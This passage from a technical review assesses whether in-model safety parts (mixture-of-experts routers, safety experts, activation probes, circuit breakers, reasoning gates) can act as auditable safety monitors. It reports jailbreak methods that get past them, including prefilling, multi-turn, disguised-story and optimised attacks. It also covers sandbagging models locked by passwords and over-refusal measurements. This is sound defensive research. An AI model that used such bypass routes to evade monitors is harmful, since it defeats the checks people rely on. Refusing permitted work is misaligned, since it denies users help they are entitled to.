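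The last column is evidence against the idea of safety experts. In gpt-oss, the first-ranked expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so it doesn't dominate the layer's output and there is little reason to count it alone. The four selected experts together receive 15% of the router's total weight, compared with 12.5% if the weight were split evenly over all 32. When the researchers counted all four, the entropy rose by an average of 38% across the three system-prompt settings they tried, and much of the apparent concentration disappeared.

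They also checked whether the outlier experts were involved in refusing. They computed a refusal direction from each expert's output, as Arditi and colleagues had done for the whole residual stream, and measured how well removing it suppressed refusals. In gpt-oss, this suppressed refusals more for experts picked for their routing than for randomly picked ones, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. The outliers may react to harmful content while other experts produce the refusal, which would match Zhao and colleagues' finding that dense models detect harm and refuse through separate mechanisms.

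Several studies have reported that silencing a few experts weakens a model's refusals, which could support the idea that some experts specialise in safety. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026), a university course project, reports a similar effect but argues against that idea. Mixtral has 256 experts across its 32 layers. Using ten harmful and ten harmless prompts, Siddiky classed 216 of them as shared between the two groups, 22 as favouring harmless prompts and 18 as favouring harmful ones. Suppressing five experts reduced restricted responses (refusals and other answers that gave no real help) from 24 to 14 per 100 harmful prompts. Suppressing a different five, chosen by how sensitive the model's loss was to their router weights, reduced them from 34 to 22.

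The intact model gave 24 restricted responses in one run and 34 in the other, so the difference between the two baselines is as large as the effect in the first experiment. In that experiment, 18 responses changed from restricted to unrestricted and 8 changed the other way. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The second experiment is more convincing, with 15 changes in one direction and 3 in the other. Siddiky didn't suppress five random experts for comparison. The suppressed experts were also ones that Mixtral used more on harmless prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they specialise in handling harm. Siddiky concludes that safety-relevant routing in Mixtral is subtle and distributed.

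The two sides disagree less than it seems. Interventions show that particular experts influence refusals, and *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) builds on that by training those experts to refuse. None of the experiments shows that a model can't refuse without those experts, or that the router sends requests to them because the requests are harmful. Whether the router or the experts make the decision matters to an auditor, because the router's weights in gpt-oss, about 92,000 per layer, are easy to list, while each expert has almost 25 million.

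### Reading the scores instead of changing them

A router that doesn't make the safety decision may still carry information about it. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, tested this on Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, two models that accept both images and text. Some of their requests paired a harmless picture with a harmless question that were dangerous only together. They collected the router scores from every mixture-of-experts layer at the last token of the prompt and trained a linear probe on them to separate safe requests from unsafe ones. If the probe flags a request, the system returns a fixed refusal and the model never starts its answer.

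| | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, model alone | 33.6% | 67.8% |
| Error rate, after the best attempt to steer the routers | 32.1% | 67.3% |
| Error rate, with the probe | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| Safe requests refused, model alone | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Safe requests refused, with the probe | 5.5% | 12.0% |

Steering, which meant raising the scores of experts that seemed to be associated with refusal, achieved almost nothing. The probe has only 6,145 parameters for Qwen3-VL and 1,729 for Kimi-VL, so it is small enough to examine.

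The original probe's weights were spread across layers and experts. Scores from the early, middle or late layers alone caught unsafe requests nearly as well as scores from all layers, although the early layers caused more false refusals. In Qwen3-VL, which has 128 experts per layer, a probe limited to 64 random experts in each layer did about as well as one limited to the 64 that mattered most to the original probe. Most of the experts chosen for steering were not ones the probe relied on.

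The router's scores are s = Wx, where x is the vector the router reads. A linear probe with weights w on those scores computes w·(Wx), which equals (Wᵀw)·x, so it is also a linear probe on x, restricted to the directions that W picks up. If the residual stream contains a signal about harm, the scores will probably contain some of it too, even if the router doesn't use it. Yang and colleagues also trained a probe on the model's final-layer activations, and it did nearly as well, with an error rate of 5.3% and an AUROC of 0.989. The result is therefore good evidence that router scores can be used to detect harm with little compute, but hardly any evidence that routing makes safety decisions.

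The detector also depends heavily on its training examples. When the researchers left out all cases that paired an unsafe image with a harmless question, the attack success rate on such cases rose from 14.5% to 83.4%. For dangerous combinations of harmless parts, it rose from 2% to 32%. The success rate fell to zero on two outside collections of unsafe requests, but a detector that flagged everything would also produce that result. A general test of image understanding better shows the loss in ordinary performance. Accuracy fell from 43% to 41.5% for Qwen3-VL and from 43% to 37% for Kimi-VL.

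As an audited component, the probe also falls short because it runs only once, before the reply.

### Paths around the router

Even a router that responded perfectly to harm would make a poor checkpoint, because it controls only what the experts add to the residual stream. It cannot block what is already there, including dangerous knowledge. In the example with four experts, if the router had selected C and D instead of A and B, the next block would still have received the token's original vector, (2, 1), plus whatever C and D added.

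Refusal signals can also bypass the router through attention blocks, which have no router in most mixture-of-experts models. Marbut and colleagues found indirect evidence that this happens. At the layer where removing the refusal direction from the whole residual stream worked best, they removed only the part they could compute from the experts' outputs. Removing a direction computed from one expert achieved 54% of the full effect on average, and removing directions from all the selected experts achieved 61%. They attribute the gap to refusal signals that bypass the experts. If anything, these percentages overstate the experts' role, because they include harmful requests that the models answered without any intervention. By the same measure, leaving the models unchanged would have scored 27%.

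The experts' share was lower when the system prompt contained safety instructions. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention carries refusals based on instructions in the prompt, while the experts store refusals learned in training. Part of the drop is arithmetical, because the models already answered more harmful requests without those instructions. Nobody has yet tested the idea directly by isolating the attention blocks.

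Many models also have shared experts, which run on every token regardless of what the router selects. DeepSeek-V4 has them, but Qwen3 does not. A shared expert meets the requirement that a checkpoint always run, which an ordinary expert does not, because the router can skip it. But a shared expert's output is still only added to the residual stream, like any other expert's.

Some routers cannot take context into account. In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 assigns experts by a fixed formula based on the token's identity, so the word "kill" goes to the same experts in a question about stopping a computer process as in a question about murder.

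Finally, a standard router cannot block an answer. It selects k experts for every token, and if a favoured expert's score drops too low, the expert with the next-highest score replaces it, so the layer always produces an output and the model always continues. To let the router veto an answer, a designer would have to add an option that blocks the layer's output, and also close off the residual stream and the attention blocks.

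## How are safety gates and safety experts built into a model?

All the designs researchers have built so far leave the residual stream open. Two use experts trained to refuse, and one trains the model to write a safety decision before it answers. AI companies also run probes on their models' activations and stop the answer if the readings look dangerous. The designs differ in which part makes the decision, what that part reads, and how much of the model can still produce an answer without it.

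### Adding safety experts to a dense model

In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) convert three layers of a dense model into mixture-of-experts layers. They train a linear probe at every layer to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones at the last token, then choose the three layers where the probe has the lowest loss on held-out prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B these are layers 13, 17 and 18. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), the finished model gave safe responses 90.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% when the researchers converted layers 8 to 10 instead.

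Each chosen layer gets three copies of its feed-forward block. The original serves as a general expert and the copies become safety experts. A new router scores all four for each token and runs the top two. Since only one of the four is general, at least one safety expert runs on every token, although its weight can be close to zero.

Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers set the general expert's score to minus infinity so that the router never selects it, and train the safety experts and routers on 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses:

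loss = next-token loss + 0.01 × load-balancing loss

The load-balancing term covers only the safety experts, so it doesn't push harmless text into them. In the second stage, the researchers freeze all the experts, add 915 harmless prompts, and train only the routers, which have about 49,000 weights in Llama:

loss = next-token loss + 0.1 × guardrail loss

The guardrail loss is −log(p_safety) for a harmful prompt and −log(p_general) for a harmless one, where p_safety is the total weight on the three safety experts. On a harmful prompt, a weight of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a weight of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. This loss trains the router to classify harm directly, and its classification sets the mix of experts, whereas an ordinary router learns about harm only as far as that helps predict text.

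Whoever runs the model can then shift the mix with a "safety temperature" τ between 0 and 1. The system adds (0.5 − τ)C to the general expert's score and (τ − 0.5)C/3 to each safety expert's score, where C is a constant. It then divides every score by

1.5^(1 − |2τ − 1|) − 1 + δ

where δ is a very small number, and applies the softmax. Near 0 or 1 the divisor is tiny, which exaggerates the differences between scores, so one side gets nearly all the weight. Suppose the router gives the general expert a score of 1, the best safety expert 0.5 and the others 0, and C is 2. The two selected experts then have these weights:

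| τ | General expert | Safety expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Sun and colleagues asked one of their models for a way to exploit a utility company's software. The model described an attack at τ = 0.1 and refused at τ = 1.

The main results use τ = 0.5. XSTest consists of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the score is the percentage of these prompts that the model doesn't refuse.

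| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, original model | 65.2 | 40.4 |
| WildJailbreak, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 77.6 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreak, UpSafe°C | 90.8 | 72.4 |
| XSTest, original model | 93.6 | 96.4 |
| XSTest, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 90.8 | 80.0 |
| XSTest, UpSafe°C | 94.0 | 82.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts achieved about half of the improvement in Llama and two thirds of it in Qwen, so at most the rest is due to the new layers. Even that comparison favours UpSafe°C, which trained 1.59 billion weights in Llama, while the ordinary fine-tuning trained 21 million. The safety scores are also lenient, because GPT-4o graded each response for harm from 1 to 5 and everything below 5 counted as safe.

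Average scores on general knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed in either model. The clearest drawback is over-refusal. Qwen's score on XSTest fell by 14 points, and on a harder set of harmless prompts, full and partial refusals together rose from 28% to 40%, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. The converted Llama also has 19.8% more weights and needs 7.3% more computation.

Sun and colleagues show that the routers give the safety experts more weight on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. But the harmless prompts came from MMLU, a set of exam questions, so the routers could have been responding to subject matter rather than to harmfulness. The three routers also control only three feed-forward blocks, not the attention blocks, the other layers or what is already in the residual stream.

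### Retraining the experts that answer jailbreaks

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* presents RASA, a method that retrains some of a mixture-of-experts model's existing experts instead of adding new ones. According to the paper, ordinary safety training can fail if it adjusts the routers and experts together, because it can lower the loss by sending harmful requests to experts that already refuse. The other experts stay unchanged, so a jailbreak that reaches them still gets a harmful answer.

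The researchers tested for this in OLMoE by recording how the original model routed jailbreak prompts, then forcing the trained models to use the same routes. In the model with all weights fine-tuned, this reduced the share of harmless responses from 99–100% to 54–61%, depending on the type of jailbreak. Much of that model's apparent safety had therefore come from the routing. In the model trained with RASA, the share fell only from 100% to 94–96%.

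RASA works with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that succeeds. For each expert it computes

Δ = how often jailbreak prompts activate it − how often refused prompts activate it

An expert that is active for 30% of the jailbreaks and 12% of the refused prompts has a Δ of 0.18. RASA freezes the routers and trains only the experts with the highest Δ to refuse. It then freezes the experts and trains the routers to treat jailbreaks like the refused versions:

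routing loss = average over layers of D_KL(average routing of refused prompts ‖ average routing of jailbreaks)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same. RASA alternates between the two steps. The routing loss compares averages over a batch, so one jailbreak with unusual routing may hardly affect it.

Training on three types of jailbreak raised the share of harmless responses to those types from 10–47% to 98–100% in OLMoE and from 4–9% to 100% in Qwen3-30B. Refusals on XSTest also rose, from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3-30B. Protection against one type didn't reliably carry over to another. After training only on jailbreaks that wrap the request in nested fiction, Qwen3 gave harmless responses to 2% of jailbreaks that scramble the text. Even after the researchers extended the method to conversations, attacks that adapt over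 several turns succeeded about half the time.

Two further experiments in OLMoE tested whether the retrained experts were responsible for the harmless responses. Restoring their original weights reduced harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts reduced them only to 92%. Copying the retrained experts into the original model raised harmless responses from 10% to 74%. These results are much stronger evidence that the experts affect safety than a correlation between routing and harm would be.

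However, these experts are not a small component. RASA selected between 234 and 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts during training, almost all of them in the first four layers. Those layers have only 256 experts in total, so RASA may have retrained most of each layer. Each expert has 6.3 million weights, so an auditor would have to study about 1.5 billion weights.

### Writing the decision down first

*AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) trains a model to write a short, human-readable plan before each answer. The plan is in JSON, a format that software can parse. One field classifies the prompt as benign, a jailbreak or an attempt to extract hidden instructions (leakage), and another gives the action: answer, refuse or deflect. The plan also lists constraints on the answer. The system logs the plan and hides it from the user.

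The model generates the answer after the plan, so its attention heads can read the plan, but they can also read the user's prompt directly. Nothing in the architecture makes the answer depend on the plan. Jampani and colleagues try to create that dependence through training. They first fine-tune the model on example plans and answers, then use reinforcement learning with a reward based on both parts:

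| Plan | Answer | Base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Safe | +2 |
| Correct | Unsafe | −2 |
| Wrong | Safe | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Unsafe | 0 |
| Malformed | Either | 0 |

The penalty for a safe answer with a wrong plan discourages the model from refusing everything, because refusals earn the full reward only if the plan identifies the threat. But the fourth row is worrying, because a model that labels a dangerous request as benign and complies gets a higher base reward than one that mislabels the request and refuses. Other terms in the reward, for safe answers and correct plans, have to make up the difference.

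When trained with plans and the conditional reward, the 3-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-3B had an attack success rate of 11.6% and refused 2.0% of harmless requests. With the same reinforcement learning but no plans, the rates were 20.5% and 15.6%. A model that wrote a free-form explanation before answering had rates of 18.9% and 9.8%. The closest comparison kept the plans but added up the rewards for plan and answer, and its rates were 24.0% and 11.0%. The improvement therefore seems to come from the conditional reward, not the plan format.

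The answer matched the plan's action on only about 80% of prompts, partly because 17% of plans were malformed. The threat label was correct on 72% of prompts, but the model behaved wrongly on only about 5%, averaged over the three equal groups of test prompts, so it often behaved correctly with a wrong or missing label. Confusing a jailbreak with a leakage attempt may do no harm, since the model should refuse both, but good behaviour is still weak evidence that the plan controlled it.

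Jampani and colleagues also describe an optional program that enforces the plan. If the plan is malformed, or if its action is "refuse" and the answer isn't a refusal, the program replaces the answer with a standard refusal. This is closer to the AND gate that a checkpoint needs, because a missing or broken plan blocks the answer. As specified, the program has no rule for cases where the plan's action is to deflect but the answer complies. It also can't catch a plan that labels a dangerous request as benign. The whole model writes that label, and although an auditor can read the plan in seconds, reading it doesn't reveal how the model arrived at it.

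### Probes that can stop the answer

Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave the main model as it is and train probes on its activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At every token t, a linear probe reads the activations of all layers, joined into one long vector ψ:

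zₜ = w·ψₜ + b

A positive z indicates harm. The researchers average z over 16 tokens in training and use a moving average when the model runs, so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm.

The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If two exchanges share a beginning and only one turns harmful, an ordinary loss would push the probe toward predicting a 50% chance of harm on the shared part. Each position's loss is therefore weighted in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at that position. For positions with scores of −3, −2 and 4, the weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997. The harmless beginning of a harmful exchange then has little effect on the loss, while one confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large effect.

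A suspicious score doesn't stop the answer by itself. It sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller language model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The combination worked better than either classifier alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the classifier and the system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as a single language-model classifier that read every exchange.

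People paid to break the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack got all eight answered. An earlier version, with two language-model classifiers and no probe, had also kept the paid attackers from getting all eight answered, but experts outside the programme then succeeded with automated tools. This illustrates Anderson's doubts about tiger teams.

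A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how it combines its readings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind probes that read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes examine only the input, which can run to a million tokens. In the researchers' tests, a probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. A short attack barely changes the average of a long prompt. If 100 attack tokens score +10 each and 899,900 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as it would be without the attack.

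Taking the highest score instead avoids the dilution, but one probe that did this flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although they had trained it only on short prompts.

They also tested a two-stage version in which the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a slightly lower error rate than using the language model for all of them, though the error bars were wide. Disguised attacks remained a serious problem. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. Google DeepMind used these findings to develop probes that it has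 since deployed in Gemini.

Blocking an answer leaves the dangerous ability in the model. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards in Fable that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's cybersecurity classifiers to block many harmless requests too. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger than for earlier models. Anthropic hasn't said whether these classifiers read activations or only text.

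### Could any of these parts serve as a reference monitor?

On the four requirements for a reference monitor, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Runs every time? | Ways around it | Tampering | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpSafe°C | Yes, in three layers | Other layers, attention, residual stream | Operator can turn it down | Routers 49,000 weights, safety experts 1.59 billion |
| RASA | No, routers can skip the retrained experts | Other experts, attention, residual stream | Prompt can influence routing | About 1.5 billion weights in OLMoE |
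| AuditPlan | Only if a program rejects missing plans | Answer can ignore the plan unless a program enforces it | Prompt can influence the plan | Short plan, written by the whole model |
| Anthropic's probe and classifier | Probe yes, classifier only if the probe is suspicious | Harm that the probe doesn't recognise | Prompt can influence the activations | Small probe, but the classifier is a language model |
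| Google's probe | On every input, but not on answers | Harm that the probe doesn't recognise, or that appears only in the answer | Prompt can influence the activations | Small probe on one layer |

The probes come closest to a small audited component for safety decisions because software outside the network can stop the output. But an attack that keeps the score from Anthropic's probe low also prevents the second classifier from running, so the probe's mistakes matter more than its share of the final score suggests. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe like Anthropic's has only about 188,000 weights, though the layers that feed it are large.

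Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test of tampering by later training. They fine-tuned the converted Llama on mathematics problems, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data, while keeping the routers and safety experts frozen. Safe responses on WildJailbreak fell from 90.8% to 76.8%. The ordinarily fine-tuned model fell further, from 77.6% to 33.6%, so the frozen parts probably helped. Still, the converted model lost 14 percentage points even though the parts an auditor would have examined hadn't changed. Either the routers now received different activations, or the rest of the model overrode the safety experts more often.

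Only the RASA researchers built an attack to avoid the safety component. Using full access to the model's weights, it searched for a string of text that would make OLMoE comply while activating the retrained experts as little as possible. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 60% after fine-tuning of all weights and 12% after RASA. This is a large improvement, but a component that an attacker can avoid one time in eight is not a reference monitor. The test also covered only one attack on one small model.

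Anthropic and Google tested whether attacks could get past their detectors, which covers the most practical kind of bypass, where the detector classifies a harmful request as harmless. Sun and colleagues measured behaviour and routing but didn't check whether the jailbreaks that still worked had been misclassified by the router or had succeeded despite correct routing. Jampani and colleagues measured how often answers matched plans, and they don't claim that the plan faithfully represents the model's internal decision. They could have tested the plan's influence on the answer by changing "refuse" to "answer" in a finished plan and letting the model continue.

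## What do circuit breakers show about stopping harm inside the network?

A probe that halts a model's output doesn't remove the model's ability to compose a harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to interrupt the process of composing one. They trained language models so that their internal activations are disrupted once they begin to produce harmful content, much as an electrical circuit breaker cuts the current during a fault.

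Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the model can still produce the harmful answer if a jailbreak gets past the refusal. The activations that produce bomb-making instructions are presumably similar however the request is worded, so the designers of a defence that acts on those activations wouldn't need to anticipate each wording.

### Representation rerouting

The method, representation rerouting, uses two collections of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers that a language model without safety training wrote. The retain set contains text the method should leave alone, such as ordinary conversations and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B, one of the two models in the main experiments, already refused most harmful requests, so a harmful request could have produced the activations of a refusal rather than those of a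 harmful answer. The researchers therefore removed requests from the circuit-breaker set, kept the harmful answers, and added examples of refusals to the retain set.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text as the model being trained. Let h be the frozen copy's activations at a chosen layer and h′ the new model's. There are two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), on the circuit-breaker set

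retain loss = ‖h − h′‖, on the retain set

Suppose h is (3, 4) for some harmful text. If h′ is also (3, 4), the rerouting loss is 1. If training turns h′ to (4, −3), which is perpendicular to h, the loss falls to 0. Turning h′ further, to (−3, −4), leaves the loss at 0 because the maximum replaces negative cosines with 0. The retain loss is the ordinary distance between h and h′ for harmless text, so it is zero only if training leaves those activations unchanged.

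The rerouting loss pushes harmful activations away from their old direction without specifying a new one. Later layers can't use the resulting activations to continue the harmful answer, and the model tends to produce a refusal or gibberish.

The balance between the losses changes over the T steps of training. At step t,

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

For Llama, α was 10 and training took 150 steps. Over those steps, the weight on breaking up harmful activations fell from 10 to 5, while the weight on preserving the rest rose from 0 to 5.

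Zou and colleagues froze each weight matrix W and trained a low-rank adapter beside it, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. A compresses the vector x to a few numbers, and B expands them again. If A compresses x to 16 numbers, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. They put adapters on every linear layer in the first 21 of Llama's 32 transformer layers and computed the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20.

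### The results in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on two small open models of the time, using plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. Scores on MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of 10, barely changed, going from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama and from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral. An earlier version of Mistral, trained to resist one attack, had an average attack success rate of 31.7% and scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench.

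The most informative attack here is prefilling. The attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here's", which skips the point where a model normally refuses. Prefilling succeeded 84.9% of the time on the original Llama and 3.3% of the time after rerouting, so the defence doesn't depend on the model deciding whether to begin an answer. In one example, the researchers prefilled the opening of instructions for making a drug. From layer 10 onwards, the activations turned away from their original directions while the model was still processing the prefilled words.

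The method also reduced compliance with requests for harmful actions. The researchers gave Llama 100 requests to use a software tool for harm, such as emailing someone about a fake lottery win. Compliance fell from 58% to 8%, and from 82% to 14% when they forced the model to begin its response with the name of the tool. Its score on ordinary tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

However, the protection depended on the kinds of harm in the training data. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on single categories of harm, each model resisted requests in its own category well, and its resistance to requests in other categories depended on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. Developers therefore still have to list the harms they want to prevent, even though the method doesn't require them to list attacks in advance.

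### What later tests found

Rerouting made models refuse more harmless requests, though the size of the increase depended on the test. On 500 requests from real conversations, Zou and colleagues found that Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a blog post published within days of the model's release, reported a rise from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful.

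In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one of its authors argued that rerouting had made the model react to alarming words rather than to the request as a whole. For example, it refused to help someone who had Covid, could hardly breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". Another commenter replied that the model also refused harmful requests translated into French and a question about putting one's boss "to sleep forever", which contains no alarming word. Both could be right, since the model might respond to both words and meaning. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's text as well as to the answer, which may be one reason the wording of a harmless prompt can trigger rerouting. The two sides had to argue from examples because the model has no separate trigger they could inspect.

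Conversations that approach a harmful goal gradually were a more serious problem. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) scored 54.2% of automated multi-turn attempts against the same Llama model as successful. They found that the model's activations for the resulting answers looked more like those for harmless text, which would explain why the circuit breaker didn't act. A disguised request can get past a probe in the same way.

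Attack success is hard to measure when a defence makes the model produce gibberish. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, attacked the released model by optimising its input vectors directly, which requires access to the model's internals. They tried six configurations on each of 41 harmful requests and kept the most harmful response to each. One automated judge counted 90% of these attacks as successful, while a second, stricter judge counted 29%. For the original Llama, the second judge's figure was 90%. Simko and colleagues think the first judge relies too much on an answer's opening words and can miss that the rest is incoherent.

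### Separating harmful from harmless activations

The rerouting loss compares a harmful text's new activations only with its old ones, so it doesn't require the new activations to be far from those of harmless text. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute over-refusal to this omission. For example, a question about what methamphetamine does to the body is harmless, but its activations are close to those of harmful text, so training disrupts them too.

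X-Boundary keeps the two original losses and adds a third, computed on pairs that each consist of a harmless but sensitive exchange b and a refusal r of a harmful request:

separation loss = max(0, cos(h′ for r, h for b))

The loss uses refusals because the other two losses together move most harmful activations toward those of refusals. Training thus pushes the region where harmful activations end up away from the sensitive but harmless activations. For comparison, Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary circuit breakers with multi-turn examples. The attack success rates below are for ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, and the over-refusal rates are for OR-Bench.

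| | Original model | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, attack success | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, over-refusal | 8.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | 76.0% | 15.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal | 1.7% | 34.0% | 5.3% |
| Mistral-7B, attack success | 70.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Mistral-7B, over-refusal | 4.3% | 55.0% | 10.3% |

X-Boundary removed most of the extra refusals with almost no loss of protection. It did less well on PHTest, another set of harmless prompts, where Llama's over-refusal rate was 13.7% originally, 52.0% with circuit breakers and 28.7% with X-Boundary. The table also suggests that the released Llama model's weakness in long conversations came partly from its training data, because ordinary circuit breakers did about as well as X-Boundary once their training included multi-turn examples.

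Simko and colleagues went further and specified where both kinds of activation should lie. Let m be the average of the new harmful activations in a batch. Their loss for harmful text is

max(0, distance(h′, m) − distance(h′, h) + margin)

which is zero only when a harmful activation is closer to the other harmful ones than to its own old position, by at least the margin. A matching loss keeps harmless activations closer to their old positions than to m. In its strongest version, which also trains against simulated attacks on the activations, the method lowered the stricter success rate from 29% to 5%, while accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed within half a point of the original model's 75.4%. RepBend, another successor to circuit breakers, had reduced that accuracy to 49%. Simko and colleagues warn that models trained in this way may still produce incoherent text when they mistake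 a harmless request for a harmful one, which could itself do damage in critical settings.

### Where the change sits

The successors are hard to audit for the same reason as the original. Each improves the boundary between harmful and harmless activations, but that boundary exists only through the combined effect of changes throughout the network. If the adapters in Llama's first 21 layers each compress their input to 16 numbers, together they contain about 27.5 million weights. An auditor would also have to study the frozen weights that supply the adapters' input. Those weights still contain everything needed for the harmful answers, since removing the adapters restores the original model.

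An experiment on hidden abilities gives some evidence of how widely a circuit breaker's effect is spread. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied models trained to answer questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They set the activations along one direction at each of a few layers to the value they have when the password is present. In eleven models, this recovered 94 to 101% of the accuracy lost when the password is absent. They then tried fixed edits of this kind on a model with a circuit breaker added to the password lock, and the model still couldn't generate coherent text. The circuit breaker acts again on every token the model processes, so later layers disrupted the repaired activations again.

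This makes rerouting harder to undo with a local edit, which helps against tampering, but it also makes it less likely that anyone will find a single place that controls whether the model breaks off. A small part could still control the effect even if changes at a few layers fail to reverse it, but the training gives no reason to expect one.

### Adding a trigger that people can inspect

A version for auditors would split the circuit breaker into a trigger, which produces a reading people can check, and a response that acts on the reading. Zou and colleagues built a simple version for comparison. Using the same training data, they fitted probes to the activations of one layer. The system checked every token of an answer and replaced the answer with a refusal if the probe flagged any of them. They set the threshold so that both approaches refused about equally many harmless requests. These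 are the average attack success rates over plain requests and four kinds of attack:

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Rerouting | 3.1% | 11.2% |

Llama's linear probe needs only about 4,096 weights, and it achieved most of the reduction. The comparison favors the probes, though, because the attackers didn't know about them and so didn't try to keep their readings low. Like any probe, they are also vulnerable to later training of the model.

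One could instead keep rerouting and add a probe that detects when the circuit breaker acts. Zou and colleagues noticed that activations often grow much larger when it does, and they suggest using a probe to stop the answer with a clear message. An operator would then know when the circuit breaker had acted, but the decision to act would still be spread over the network. The probe would not catch the multi-turn attacks, because the circuit breaker failed to act in them.

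In other designs, the trigger controls the response. In *SafeSwitch* (2025), one small network predicts whether the request is harmful and another predicts whether the model will comply. If together they predict an unsafe answer, the system switches to a version of the unembedding trained to favour refusals. The unembedding is a good place to intervene because every path through a transformer ends there.

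Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, use an even simpler trigger for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. At the third token of the reasoning, a linear gate computes

score = (h − c)·w

where h is the activation at one layer, c is the average activation in the gate's training data, and w points from the average for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. If the score reaches a threshold, the system adds a separately trained vector to h, once. The model's weights don't change.

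On a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, this raised the share of harmful requests with safe reasoning and a safe answer from 29% to 82%. Adding the vector to every request, without the gate, produced identical outputs on these requests, so the gate had apparently flagged all of them. The remaining 18% therefore failed because adding the vector wasn't enough, not because the gate missed them. With a circuit breaker spread over the network, nobody could have told which of these had gone wrong. The gate also prevented nearly all the extra refusals of harmless requests. The model originally refused 5.3% of them, compared with 10.7% when the vector was added to every request and 5.4% with the gate. The harmful requests were direct, so the experiment doesn't show how well the gate would handle users who try to fool it.

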